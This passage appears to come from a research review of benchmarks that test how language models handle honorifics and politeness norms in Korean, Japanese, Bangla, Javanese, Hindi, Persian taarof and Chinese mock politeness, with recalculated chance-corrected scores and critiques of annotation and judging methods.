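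The human labels are also less reliable for *hapsyo*. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.95 for *hae*, 0.80 for *haeyo* and 0.65 for *hapsyo*. All three annotators agreed on 98 of the 101 *hae* answers but on only 40 of the 54 *hapsyo* answers. The panel with the program matched the majority label on all 54, including the 14 disputed answers, so the disputes were probably over something simple. An annotator may have overlooked an ending or, in line with Byon's description, accepted a mixture of the two polite levels as formal enough.

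Outsiders cannot check these explanations against the answers because the LoCar data belong partly to an industry partner and are not public. The Korean telecoms company KT similarly restricts K-Pragmatics, a test that covers honorifics. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the test as proprietary.

*KITE* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), a public alternative, also uses rules to mark answers but makes a coarser distinction. In its 25 honorific items, the model has to convert a sentence between polite and casual speech, so a model that confuses *haeyo* with *hapsyo* could still pass. The main results combine these items with 75 others on acrostics, grammatical particles and number words. GPT-4o scored 61 percent on this Korean-specific part and 89 percent on the general instructions, but the combined score is weak evidence of how well it handles politeness.

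The method works only where grammar puts politeness in a predictable place. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that it would not transfer to languages that express politeness in other ways. An English assistant can say "You're low on fuel" to a friend or a stranger, and no list of endings would show which one it was addressing. Even in Korean, as with *desu* and *masu* in Japanese, a rude sentence can have a polite ending.

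The check also covers only respect for the listener. Korean has separate markers of respect for the people a sentence mentions. For example, *hamnida* ("does") becomes *hasimnida* when the person doing the action deserves respect. Both end in *-mnida*, so a program that looks only at the ending cannot detect whether the assistant has spoken respectfully about the driver's grandmother.

### An earlier test in Japanese

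Japanese and Korean mark respect for the people mentioned in a sentence in similar ways. In an earlier test of this in Japanese, *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023) gave GPT-3 a sentence and a description of the relationships between the people involved. For example, if the sentence said that Yamada had received something, the model had to change the verb to its respectful form when Yamada was the speaker's supervisor, and leave the sentence as it was when Yamada was a colleague on casual terms. The researchers built the items from 39 templates and marked the verbs by hand.

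With only a prompt, GPT-3 got 21 percent of the simple sentences right and 10 to 17 percent of the complex ones. In almost all cases it only changed the verb ending from *-suru* to *-shimasu*, which is polite to the listener but shows no particular respect for Yamada. This was partly because the prompt asked for a "proper honorific sentence", which can include ordinary polite forms.

After further training on 273 examples, a version of GPT-3 scored 99 percent on simple sentences but only 23 to 45 percent on complex ones. It had difficulty with quotations, such as one in which Takahashi says "Kimura is going home". The speaker owes Kimura respect, but Takahashi does not, so the verb inside the quotation marks should be plain. The model kept the respectful form, as if the words were the speaker's own. *Do Large Language Models Understand Japanese Honorifics Based on Contextual Information?*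 (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2024) later included GPT-4 and still found more room for improvement on complicated sentences than on simple ones.

This test requires slightly more social judgment than LoCar, because the prompt describes the relationship and the model has to work out which form to use. The prompt still reveals much of the answer, with sentences such as "The speaker uses honorifics for Tanaka". Newer Japanese tests describe the situation instead. In *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation*, Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2026) have models write emails in six kinds of status relationship and score how well the wording fits.

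Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested whether a model with only 1.5 billion parameters changed its preferred honorific wording when the scenario changed. It did so in 93 percent of 56 items. But Braun supplied both wordings, and the model only had to assign one a higher probability than the other, whereas LoCar's models had to produce the right ending and use it throughout the answer.

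## Bangla forms of address inferred from the situation

Bangla, also called Bengali, has three words for "you". Speakers use *apni* with elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* with peers and as a polite form for someone younger, and *tui* with close friends, siblings and children. Verb endings change with the pronoun, so speakers must choose a form even when they leave the pronoun out. LoCar's prompts specified the Korean speech level, but in ordinary Bangla conversation the speaker has to infer the form from the situation.

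Speakers also address people by kinship words, even when they are not related. They may call a stranger *bhai* (brother), *apa* (elder sister) or *chacha* (father's brother), depending on the stranger's age and sex. Using an elder's name alone often sounds disrespectful. Some kinship words differ by religion. A mother's sister is *khala* in Muslim families and *mashi* in Hindu ones, and a father's sister is *fupu* or *pishi*.

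*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out Bangla forms of address from the situation. Native speakers wrote and verified its 1,719 items, which cover forms of address, kinship puzzles and social customs.

### From the situation to the answer

In one item, an elderly aunt affectionately asks her sister's young daughter a question. The model has to choose the letter for the form of address, *apni*, *tumi* or *tui*, that the aunt would conventionally use with the girl in urban Bangladesh.

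The aunt is older, so she owes the girl no deference. They are family and the tone is affectionate, so *apni* would sound distant. *Tumi* fits as the polite form for someone younger, and *tui* because they are close. Sijan and colleagues print this item without its answer, but their description of the pronouns supports both *tumi* and *tui*. Annotators gave each pronoun item a primary answer and, where another form was also acceptable, a secondary one. A model gets full credit for either.

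Items on kinship words have four options and one correct answer. In one, the model must choose what Arnab Roy would call his father's sister from *pishi*, *mashi*, *khala* and *fupu*. Only *pishi* and *fupu* mean a father's sister, and Roy's Hindu name makes *pishi* the right choice. A wrong answer also shows which cue the model missed, since *mashi* means a mother's sister and *fupu* is the word Muslims use.

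Each question makes clear that the form of address is being tested and lists the possible forms, so a correct answer does not show what the model would write in a message of its own. LocQA's question about phone greetings has the same limitation.

### What a score is worth after guessing

Six lifelong residents of Bangladesh, four Muslim and two Hindu, developed the items. In the pronoun items, they varied the setting, the relative age and gender of the speakers, the tone and the purpose of the remark. Two annotators labelled each item, with an overall kappa of 0.82, and the team discarded about 13 percent of the drafts as ambiguous or not grounded enough in the culture.

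Sijan and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, all of which now have successors. On the 982 items on forms of address, accuracy ranged from 46.2 percent for Llama 3 8B to 81.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A model could get a fair share of these right without reading the situation. Of the 590 pronoun items, 433 accept one of three pronouns and 157 accept two, so the expected score from random guessing is:

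(433 × 1/3 + 157 × 2/3) / 590 ≈ 42.2%

The other 392 address items, on kinship words and titles, have four options and a chance score of 25 percent. For all the address items together, chance is:

(590 × 0.422 + 392 × 0.25) / 982 ≈ 35.3%

The usual correction gives the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that a model has covered:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

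For Llama 3 8B this is (0.462 − 0.353) / (1 − 0.353), or about 17 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from 81.2 to about 71 percent. The table applies the same correction to each domain:

| Domain | Items | Chance | Lowest score (corrected) | Highest score (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of address | 982 | 35.3% | 46.2% (17%) | 81.2% (71%) |
| Kinship puzzles | 345 | 25% | 31.9% (9%) | 92.5% (90%) |
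| Social customs | 392 | 25% | 42.8% (24%) | 86.7% (82%) |

The address score also combines two abilities, skill with pronouns and skill with kinship words and titles. Sijan and colleagues' published statistics imply that Llama 3 8B got 233 of the 590 pronoun items wrong and only 97 of the 392 other address items right. The latter is 24.7 percent, no better than chance. Its corrected score of 17 percent therefore reflects some skill with pronouns but none with kinship words and titles. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 85 percent of the pronoun items and 75 percent of the others right.

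The other two domains provide less evidence about politeness. The kinship puzzles mostly test logic, such as working out who "the daughter of the son of the father of Rashed's father's sister" is to Rashed. The customs items concern manners, but some of the wrong options are absurd. For example, when a guest politely refuses food, one option is to be happy that the food won't go to waste. A model that can rule out such options could score above the 25 percent expected from guessing among all four.

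Eleven of the 12 models also showed a religious bias in kinship terms, mixing up Hindu and Muslim terms more often in one direction than the other. GPT-4o made 42 of its 47 such errors in the same direction. Sijan and colleagues report that most models tended to use Muslim terms for Hindu speakers, but the caption to their detailed counts defines the columns the other way round. They suspect that minority usage is rare in the training data. The prompts may have contributed, because they specified Bangladeshi practice and most Bangladeshis are Muslim.

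### Too formal with younger people

When models chose the wrong pronoun, it was usually too formal. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often picked *apni* where a Bangladeshi would prefer *tumi* or *tui*. Overly familiar pronouns were rare in every model family.

Sijan and colleagues used chi-square tests to find out where the errors occurred. These tests compare the number of errors in each group of items with the number expected if the grouping made no difference. A larger chi-square value means a more uneven spread, although the threshold for significance depends on the number of groups.

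| Factor | Chi-square across the 12 models | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relative age | 7.7 to 108.9 | 12 |
| Setting | 18.2 to 63.0 | 12 |
| Tone | 0.7 to 26.9 | 2 |
| Purpose of the remark | 0.8 to 10.8 | 1 |
| Gender | 0.4 to 5.5 | 0 |

Errors were more common than expected in informal settings and when an elder addressed someone younger. They were less common in offices and universities, and when a younger person addressed an elder.

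Sijan and colleagues do not give numerical error rates for each age relation, but the chi-square values limit what those rates can be. Gemma 3 12B had the highest value, 108.9, and got 34 percent of all pronoun items wrong. The three age relations have roughly equal numbers of items. If the model's error rate between peers matched its overall rate, it was wrong about 59 percent of the time when an elder spoke to someone younger and 9 percent of the time when someone younger spoke to an elder. Other combinations are possible, but the elder-to-younger rate must be between about 48 and 63 percent if it is the highest of the three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, assuming that the peer rate matched the overall rate gives 23 percent for elder to younger and 6 percent for younger to elder.

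The excess formality and the trouble with younger listeners are probably the same failure. A model that favours *apni* will usually be right when the listener is an elder, but it will make errors when a mother speaks to her son. Good results with elders are therefore weak evidence that a model understands hierarchy, since a model that always answered *apni* would also do well on those items.

Sijan and colleagues checked whether unequal category sizes distorted the address score, because there are 200 items on general social interaction but only 50 set in hospitals. The average over items and the average over categories differed by less than 2 percent, and they concluded that the score reflects true competence.

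This check cannot detect a failure that depends on age, because every setting can contain all three age relations. Suppose a third of the items in each setting are elder-to-younger, and a model gets 40 percent of those right and 95 percent of the rest. It will score about 77 percent in hospitals, offices and families, and so will both averages, however many items each setting has. An evaluator would have to report accuracy separately for each age relation to expose the problem.

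### When two pronouns are right

Because the benchmark accepts either of two pronouns for the aunt, a model does not lose marks for choosing *tumi* when the annotators slightly preferred *tui*. But this rule also hides any tendency to favour one of the two. A model could choose the more formal pronoun on all 157 items with two accepted answers and score 100 percent on them. An assistant that did this in every family conversation would never use a wrong pronoun, though it might sound oddly reserved. The benchmark already records which answer is primary, so its results could also include how often each model chose that answer.

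Sijan and colleagues also looked at how models divided probability among the three pronouns. Five of the six models they could examine typically gave almost all of it to one pronoun, whether the item had one accepted answer or two. The researchers take this as a sign that models do not reflect the variation among human annotators.

That seems right about variation, but it does not show that the models address people badly. The prompt required a single-letter answer, and a person who always says *tumi* to her niece is also predictable. The result matters more for an assistant that writes for many families, since it may give them all the same form of address.

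### Javanese: a default in the other direction

Javanese marks politeness through vocabulary and word endings, and Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, distinguish four levels. Their dataset, Unggah-Ungguh, has 4,024 sentences, taken mainly from a dictionary that labels each with its level. One sentence, about a woman called Srini eating, changes like this:

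| Level | "Ate" | Noun ending | Typical listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ngoko* | *mangan* | *-e* | An equal or someone of lower status |
| *Ngoko Alus* | *dhahar* | *-e* | Someone of slightly higher status |
| *Krama* | *nedha* | *-ipun* | A stranger or someone of higher status |
| *Krama Alus* | *dhahar* | *-ipun* | Someone of much higher status |

GPT-4o labelled 53.5 percent of the sentences correctly. It recognized 91 percent of the *Ngoko* sentences and 82 percent of the *Krama Alus* ones, but only 26 percent of *Krama* and none of the 590 in *Ngoko Alus*, which combines a respectful verb with informal endings. A small Javanese model trained on part of the dataset labelled 96 percent of the remaining sentences correctly, so the sentences contain enough information to identify the level. *LoraxBench* (2025), a benchmark for 20 Indonesian languages, tests Javanese only in *Ngoko* and *Krama*,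 so it would not reveal GPT-4o's failure on *Ngoko Alus*.

In another task, models wrote a two-line conversation for each of 160 situations, such as a grandchild handing a grandmother her glasses. The prompt described the roles and relative status of speakers A and B. The trained classifier judged the level of each line, and only one level counted as correct.

Here the published figures show what a fixed answer would score. *Ngoko* is the correct level for 69 of speaker A's lines and 97 of speaker B's:

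| Strategy or model | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four levels | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Always *Ngoko* | 43.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.1% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3% | 60.0% |
| Sailor2 8B | 48.8% | 58.1% |

For speaker B, the ordinary correction for guessing, which assumes a 25 percent chance of guessing right, would give GPT-4o about 47 percent. But its score only matched that of always answering *Ngoko*, and no model beat that score, even when the prompt explained how to use the four levels. This match does not prove that GPT-4o wrote only *Ngoko*, but Farhansyah and colleagues report that the models used it for most of their dialogues.

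The correction for BanglaSocialBench has the same weakness, because it assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks each option equally often. If *apni* is right for more than 42.2 percent of the pronoun items, a model that always chose it would appear to have some skill. Sijan and colleagues could settle this by publishing the score a model would get by always choosing *apni*, and the same for each other pronoun.

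Models were too formal in Bangla and too informal in Javanese, so over-politeness is not a general trait of language models. Both teams suspect that the training text is the cause, because the large Bangla sources are mostly formal and informal *Ngoko* dominates existing Javanese collections. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by changing a model's training data.

Accepting only one level as correct may also make the Javanese results look worse than they are. Farhansyah and colleagues write that a student should answer a teacher in *Krama Alus*, yet a sample item labels such a reply *Krama*, perhaps because the student is talking about what he himself ate. Still, a model that chose the neighbouring level would get no more credit than one that answered the teacher in *Ngoko*.

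### Honorifics in Wikipedia and in model output

Hindi and Bengali also mark respect for the person a sentence is about. In Hindi, "she is a doctor" can be *ve chikitsak hain*, with respect, or *vaha chikitsak hai*, without it. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined this choice in about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language and in texts by six models. It left out forms of "you" because they depend too much on the relationship between speaker and listener, which BanglaSocialBench tries to specify.

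GPT-4o's use of honorifics depended heavily on the task:

| Text | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 77.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, writing directly about a named person | 61.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, translating its own English paragraph about that person | 56.1% | 48.8% |

In Bengali, the model used honorifics about as often as Wikipedia when it wrote directly, but far less often when it translated. English "she" doesn't mark the distinction, so the model had to infer it from the description. In the same comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's use of honorifics fell from 99.6 to 49.8 percent. Testing only direct writing would have missed this drop. The Bengali figures are rough, however, because GPT-4o also labelled the texts, and its Bengali labels on Wikipedia articles agreed only moderately with those of native speakers (kappa 0.47).

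Wikipedia is also a doubtful standard for judging the models. On Hindi Wikipedia, Mukherjee and colleagues counted 4.52 articles with honorifics for every one without when the subject was male, but 2.12 when the subject was female. Malala Yousafzai receives honorifics on Bengali Wikipedia but not on Hindi Wikipedia. A model that treated men and women equally would differ from Hindi Wikipedia, and few people would call that a mistake. Comparing models with Wikipedia shows where they depart from editors' habits, which may need changing.

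The form native speakers would use themselves is a better standard, but speakers did not fully agree on it. Mukherjee and colleagues had two native speakers per language read 100 articles. The two readers almost always agreed on which form the text contained, with a kappa of 0.97 for Hindi and 0.89 for Bengali. Their agreement on which form they would use themselves was lower, at 0.75 for Hindi and 0.60 for Bengali.

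### Disputed items and the norm that is left

Agreement in BanglaSocialBench was 0.82 overall, but it similarly varied by setting. For the primary pronoun, it ranged from 0.79 in hospitals to 0.64 in general social interaction, the largest group. Models also made more errors than expected in informal social settings, so a native speaker might defend some of their apparent errors.

Annotators discussed their disagreements, and senior annotators then verified the result. Annotators were to choose what most Bangladeshis would expect rather than what they themselves preferred. The team revised or removed any item that remained ambiguous or contentious.

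Some of these removals clearly improve the test. If a draft does not say how well two people know each other, there may be nothing to infer. But other disputes may reflect real differences between generations, regions or social classes. In one surviving item, a teenage boy asks an elderly cobbler to clean his shoes. The cobbler's age calls for *apni*, but the boy is a customer giving an order to a man in a humble trade, which could favour a less formal pronoun. If annotators disagree on such cases and drop them, age and status will call for the same pronoun in more of the remaining items. Those items are easier for a model, and the test will omit situations in which people are most likely to take offence.

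The benchmark also covers only Standard Colloquial Bangla. Sijan and colleagues warn that speakers of regional varieties such as Sylheti or Chittagonian may use other forms, which the scoring would count as wrong. A high score therefore means a model follows a widely shared national norm, but is little evidence of how it would handle a regional or contested one.

Evaluators could keep the disputed items as a separate subset and publish how native speakers voted on each. If 13 of 20 people chose *tumi* and 7 chose *apni*, they could compare a model's probabilities with that split. This would require more raters, because when only two annotators disagree, they may represent different social groups, or one may have misread the item.

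## Persian taarof: polite replies that break the norm

At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver may tell his passenger "Be my guest this time" but still expect the fare. An Iranian passenger would insist on paying. A visitor who answers "That's very kind, thank you so much!" and gets out has said nothing rude, but has taken a free ride the driver never meant to give. The visitor's mistake was accepting the offer, not using the wrong verb ending or pronoun.

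The driver's offer is taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and turn down things they may want. A hungry guest says she isn't hungry, a shopkeeper refuses a customer's money, and a footballer plays down praise for his winning goal. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a rule of thumb for food, in which the guest refuses the first two offers and accepts the third, which is sincere.

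### How TaarofBench encodes a scenario

Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, turned such situations into 450 short role-plays called TaarofBench. Each has six parts:

I = {E, Ru, Rm, C, U, A}

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Environment | An office in Iran |
| Ru | Role of the user | Boss |
| Rm | Role of the model | Employee |
| C | Context | The boss gets up to pour himself some coffee |
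| U | What the user says | "Do you want some coffee?" |
| A | Expected behaviour | Decline at first, then accept |

The model receives everything except the expected behaviour and writes the next turn of the conversation. The prompt mentions Iran but not taarof or politeness, so the model has to infer that the situation calls for a ritual refusal and then write one. BanglaSocialBench, by contrast, lists the possible answers.

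The scenarios cover 30 types of taarof that Sadr and colleagues found in 15 academic and cultural references. In 44 percent of cases the model has to start the ritual, for instance by hesitating before asking a favour. In 26 percent it has to recognize a formulaic offer, and in 31 percent it has to return the user's taarof, as when two friends compete to pay a bill. Five native speakers reviewed all the items.

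Taarof would be out of place in about 30 percent of the scenarios. In one, an employee brings a traditional drink from her culture to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, who would seem disrespectful if he declined. In another, a guest of honour at a gala receives a souvenir. Without these scenarios, a model could score well by refusing everything.

These items are less good at catching models that ignore taarof. In the examples Sadr and colleagues print, the right reply is to accept, which a model with no knowledge of taarof would do anyway. A high score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a model understands taarof unless it also does well where taarof is expected.

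### Models that reply like polite foreigners

None of the five models did. Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian text. They also had 33 people, in three groups of 11, answer 30 of the scenarios.

| Group | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
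| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The human samples are small, but the gap of at least 40 points between models and native speakers is far too large to be sampling error. The ranking of the models is less certain. Llama 3, one of the two smallest, scored highest where taarof was expected, at 41.7 percent, but DeepSeek V3 was only five points behind.

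The non-Iranians' mistakes show how taarof can go wrong. In one scenario, a guest has already declined chocolate a couple of times and the host says "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should now take a piece, but one participant wrote "Excuse me? I said no!"

Sadr and colleagues also removed the words "in Iran" from the prompts. Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5, but the three larger models hardly changed. In an English prompt that names no country, little indicates that taarof is expected, so the score measures how often ordinary good manners happen to satisfy the Persian norm. Saying "you shouldn't have" on receiving a gift is polite in both cultures, for example, and all the models did best on gifts. Most of the larger models' 34 to 42 percent may therefore be coincidence. Naming the country helped much more with facts, such as the colour of a pumpkin in Japan.

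Persian prompts helped much more. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent where taarof was expected. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The larger models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that an English prompt about Iran did not bring out. Similarly, the models tested in CAPRI could name the user's country but not apply its units.

*TARAZ* (2026), a later Persian benchmark, cites these gains as evidence that English-only tests do not show real understanding of another language. An English score would underestimate how well DeepSeek V3 served users in Tehran, but it is still relevant for someone who asks in English how to answer an Iranian host. The 68.6 percent is not directly comparable with the native speakers' 81.8 percent, because the human figures come from the English version and Iranians might use more taarof when they answer in Persian.

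### What the politeness classifier passed

Sadr and colleagues then ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open-source classifier from Intel that sorts text into four grades of politeness. It labelled 84.5 percent of them "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7 percent met the Persian norm.

The two percentages also set a limit on how many violations the classifier can have caught. The overlap between polite replies and wrong ones is smallest if every reply that met the norm was also polite:

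Replies that broke the norm: 100 − 41.7 = 58.3%

Polite replies that broke the norm, at least: 84.5 − 41.7 = 42.8%

Share of violations that the classifier passed, at least: 42.8 / 58.3 ≈ 73%

Even if Polite Guard passed every correct reply, which is the most favourable assumption, it also passed nearly three-quarters of the wrong ones. The true share could be higher, but Sadr and colleagues do not publish the cross-tabulation needed to calculate it.

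Polite Guard passed the model's reply to a co-worker who offers it some of his food at lunch: "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some". Brown and Levinson would call its warm appreciation positive politeness, and the reply would be ideal in many offices, but in Iran the model should have refused first. Polite Guard also passed replies in which the model thanked a fellow student for praising its handwriting and explained how hard it had practised, or asked a woman in a grocery shop outright to get down a jar of saffron.

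A developer who monitored an assistant with this classifier would see 84.5 percent and probably move on to other problems. Using the classifier's score as a training reward would be worse, because it would reinforce the quick, grateful acceptance that breaks the norm. The evidence covers only one classifier and one small model, writing in English. But a better classifier would still share the limitation of Havaldar and colleagues' politeness scorers, because it would receive the passenger's reply without the driver's offer.

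### A judge with the answer in hand

The 41.7 percent figure depends on GPT-4's judgments of whether each reply met the expectation. Sadr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the expected behaviour along with the scenario, whereas LoCar's judges had no reference answer. GPT-4 therefore didn't need to know about taarof, and gaps in its knowledge should not have raised the scores. It agreed with human labels on 47 of 50 replies (94 percent), though with a sample that small, true agreement could be anywhere from about 84 to 98 percent. Even if agreement were 84 percent and every error had lowered the models' scores, the best model would still be more than 20 points below native speakers.

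Asking the judge a narrow question makes it reliable but also lets strange replies pass. In one item, a friend at a cinema offers to buy the popcorn, and the model should insist on paying. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 did insist, but it explained that the friend was "a guest in our home", and GPT-4, the judge, still passed the reply.

GPT-4 could also be too strict as a judge. When a grandfather offers the front seat of the car, the grandchild should leave the better seat to him. Llama 3 asked to sit in the back because it liked looking out of the window, and GPT-4 marked this reply as a failure. GPT-4 passed a later version that gave a humbler reason, not wanting to take the grandfather's seat. Sadr and colleagues explain that a refusal should express humility, not a preference. This is a fair point about taarof, but the written expectation covers only who gets the seat.

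Models can also follow the norm for bad reasons. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met the norm 43.6 percent of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9 percent when the user was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 46.4 and 32.7 percent of the time. Some research suggests that Iranians do use more taarof with women, but the models often gave other reasons, such as that custom requires the man to pay for the meal. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as the norm requires, but told her that sharing food was inappropriate given their genders. An Iranian colleague might well find that reply less polite than accepting immediately.

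### Counts that do not add up

The main text of *We Politely Insist* describes 100 original scenarios, each with two variants by GPT-4, which would total 300. The appendix gives 150 originals, which would total 450 and match the split into 345 training and 105 test scenarios, so the 100 is probably an error.

DeepSeek V3's overall score of 56.2 percent, the highest of the five, is harder to explain. Suppose it had the best result of any model, 93 percent, on the items where taarof is out of place. With a 70/30 mix, its overall score would be:

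0.7 × 36.6 + 0.3 × 93 ≈ 53.5%

It would have needed 102 percent on those items to reach 56.2 percent. The fine-tuning results imply that the true mix was closer to 69/31, but even with that mix it would have needed more than 99 percent.

One possible explanation is that the overall scores cover only the training scenarios. Llama 3's published overall score, 54.8 percent, matches its score on those scenarios before fine-tuning. Taarof is out of place in about a third of them, so DeepSeek V3 could have reached 56.2 percent by scoring 93 percent on that third and about 38 percent on the rest. Sadr and colleagues have published their data and code, so someone could check this explanation.

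The main findings do not depend on this number, since they concern the two kinds of scenario separately.

### Did fine-tuning teach taarof or the test?

Sadr and colleagues tried three ways to improve Llama 3. The first was to put 12 worked examples in the prompt, one per topic. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good replies. The third was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a good reply over a bad one to the same scenario.

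| Method | Expected, training items | Expected, test items | Out of place, training items | Out of place, test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 39.4% | 37.2% | 86.6% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | – | 57.6% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.5% | 59.0% | 98.2% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 68.4% | 79.5% | 85.7% | 70.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model the training scenarios. The fine-tuned model scored 93.5 percent on those but 59.0 percent on new ones, hardly better than with 12 prompt examples and no fine-tuning.

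The DPO model shows no sign of memorization, and oddly, it did better on new scenarios than on the ones it was trained on. Chance may explain much of that difference because, judging by the percentages, the test set has only 78 items where taarof is expected, and these come in groups of near-copies. Over all 309 such items, the model got about 71 percent right. That is a large improvement, but it is further from the native speakers' 81.8 percent than the headline figure of 79.5 percent.

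DPO taught the model something more selective than refusing more often, although more frequent refusals alone could have produced a gain this large. If the model had learned only to refuse more, it would have become worse on items where taarof is out of place. It did about as well on them as before, going from 97 to 96 correct on the 112 such items in the training set and from 17 to 19 on the 27 in the test set.

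It is doubtful that this amounts to competence, because the test so closely resembles the training. Sadr and colleagues kept variants of the same scenario in the same set, but the training and test sets cover the same 12 topics and often share the same written expectation, such as declining an invitation at first. GPT-4 also wrote the variants, supplied some of the training replies and judged the results. A stronger test would use different scenario writers and judges. It would also run for several turns, because a model that always declined the coffee would pass the current item about the boss without having to stop refusing at the right moment.

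The remaining failures are mostly cases with no offer to refuse. When a grandfather asked about a holiday destination, the DPO model suggested the Caspian Sea, although a grandson should let his elders speak first. Other items raise doubts about the norm. In one, an employee with a seafood allergy hears his boss propose sushi, and the expected behaviour is to keep his dietary needs to himself at first. Llama 3 said it would look for a sushi restaurant without seafood, which is unhelpful, but few people would want an assistant to advise silence. Another scenario has a professor in Iran invite students to a Thanksgiving dinner, the kind of detail that Marco-Bench-MIF replaced.

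### Later evidence on Persian

All five models date from 2024, but their results are still cited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that "frontier models" fall more than 40 percent short of native speakers, and warns that a good score on a Western politeness scale does not guarantee appropriate behaviour. The warning still holds because it concerns the scale, but the gap was measured on GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and nobody seems to have published a retest on current models.

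The most similar later test is DivanBench, by Sakhaeirad and colleagues. It covers 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof, and describes each one twice, once with people following it and once with people breaking it. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room and the younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. The model has to classify their behavior as following Persian tradition or not.

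Most of the seven small open models accepted scenes too often. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92 percent of the correct scenes but rejected only 31 percent of the violations. Qwen2 7B accepted 84 percent and rejected 19 percent, so its average accuracy was little better than chance. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63 percent and rejected 73 percent, while Dorna2, a related model trained on Persian, accepted 91 percent and rejected 30 percent.

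Extra training on Persian text did not help in TaarofBench either, where the first Dorna scored slightly below plain Llama 3 in both languages. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suspect that Persian texts mostly mention customs with approval, so models learn to approve of any scene containing one. That would explain the warm greeting from the sofa, but they did not test this. They also wrote the questions themselves and did not measure agreement among other Iranians.

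DivanBench has no separate score for taarof, so it cannot show whether models have improved at it. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes *TaarofBench* for covering only one kind of interaction in one culture, and argues that a test of cultural alignment should cover much more. The criticism is right that a taarof score alone cannot establish cultural alignment. But a broad test that reports only an average would give the developer of an assistant for Iran very little information about how it handles taarof in situations like the taxi example.

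### Chinese mock politeness: courteous words as an insult

People can also use polite wording to insult someone. A man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant in China and blames the traffic. His friend replies that it is already a great honour for the restaurant to be graced with the presence of such a busy man. The language is elevated and respectful, but everyone at the table understands it as a complaint.

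Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, call this mock politeness, a kind of impoliteness in which the wording clashes with the context or with the rest of what the speaker says. They collected 100 Chinese dialogues, 60 from sources such as television dramas and interviews and 40 simulated, and asked six models to label each one as polite, impolite or mock polite. The models were newer than those in TaarofBench and included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts:

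| Prompt | Lowest model | Highest model | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 72% | 86% | 80.8% |
| One example per label | 70% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Definitions of the labels | 78% | 91% | 82.7% |
| Definitions and examples | 83% | 88% | 85.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that including pragmatic theory in the prompt significantly improves recognition. But definitions alone produced an average gain of only two dialogues out of 100 per model, and two of the six models did slightly worse with them. The evidence for the combined prompt is stronger, because five of the six models did better with it than with the basic prompt and the sixth did equally well. The claim that Chinese models outperform American ones is weak, because GPT-5.1 was the only American model tested and it beat both of Alibaba's Qwen models on the basic prompt.

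Zhang and colleagues found that, without definitions, Kimi often mistook mock politeness for politeness. They put this confusion at 8 to 10 percent. If that is a share of all 100 dialogues, and the three labels were about equally common, Kimi mistook 8 to 10 of about 33 mock-polite dialogues for polite ones, or between a quarter and a third. The impoliteness results support this reading. The paper reports that Kimi identified impoliteness with an accuracy of 28 to 31 percent and calls the result stable, which makes sense only if these are also shares of all the dialogues. With equally common labels, a model that caught just 31 percent of the impolite dialogues could not score above 77 percent overall, and Kimi never scored below 78.

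Unlike Polite Guard, these models had the dialogue and its context, and a prompt that listed mock politeness as one of three possible answers, which would alert any reader to the possibility. A user who pastes in a message and asks for help with a reply gives no such warning. The task also tests only labeling, so a model could recognize the sarcasm at the barbecue and still answer it with cheerful thanks.

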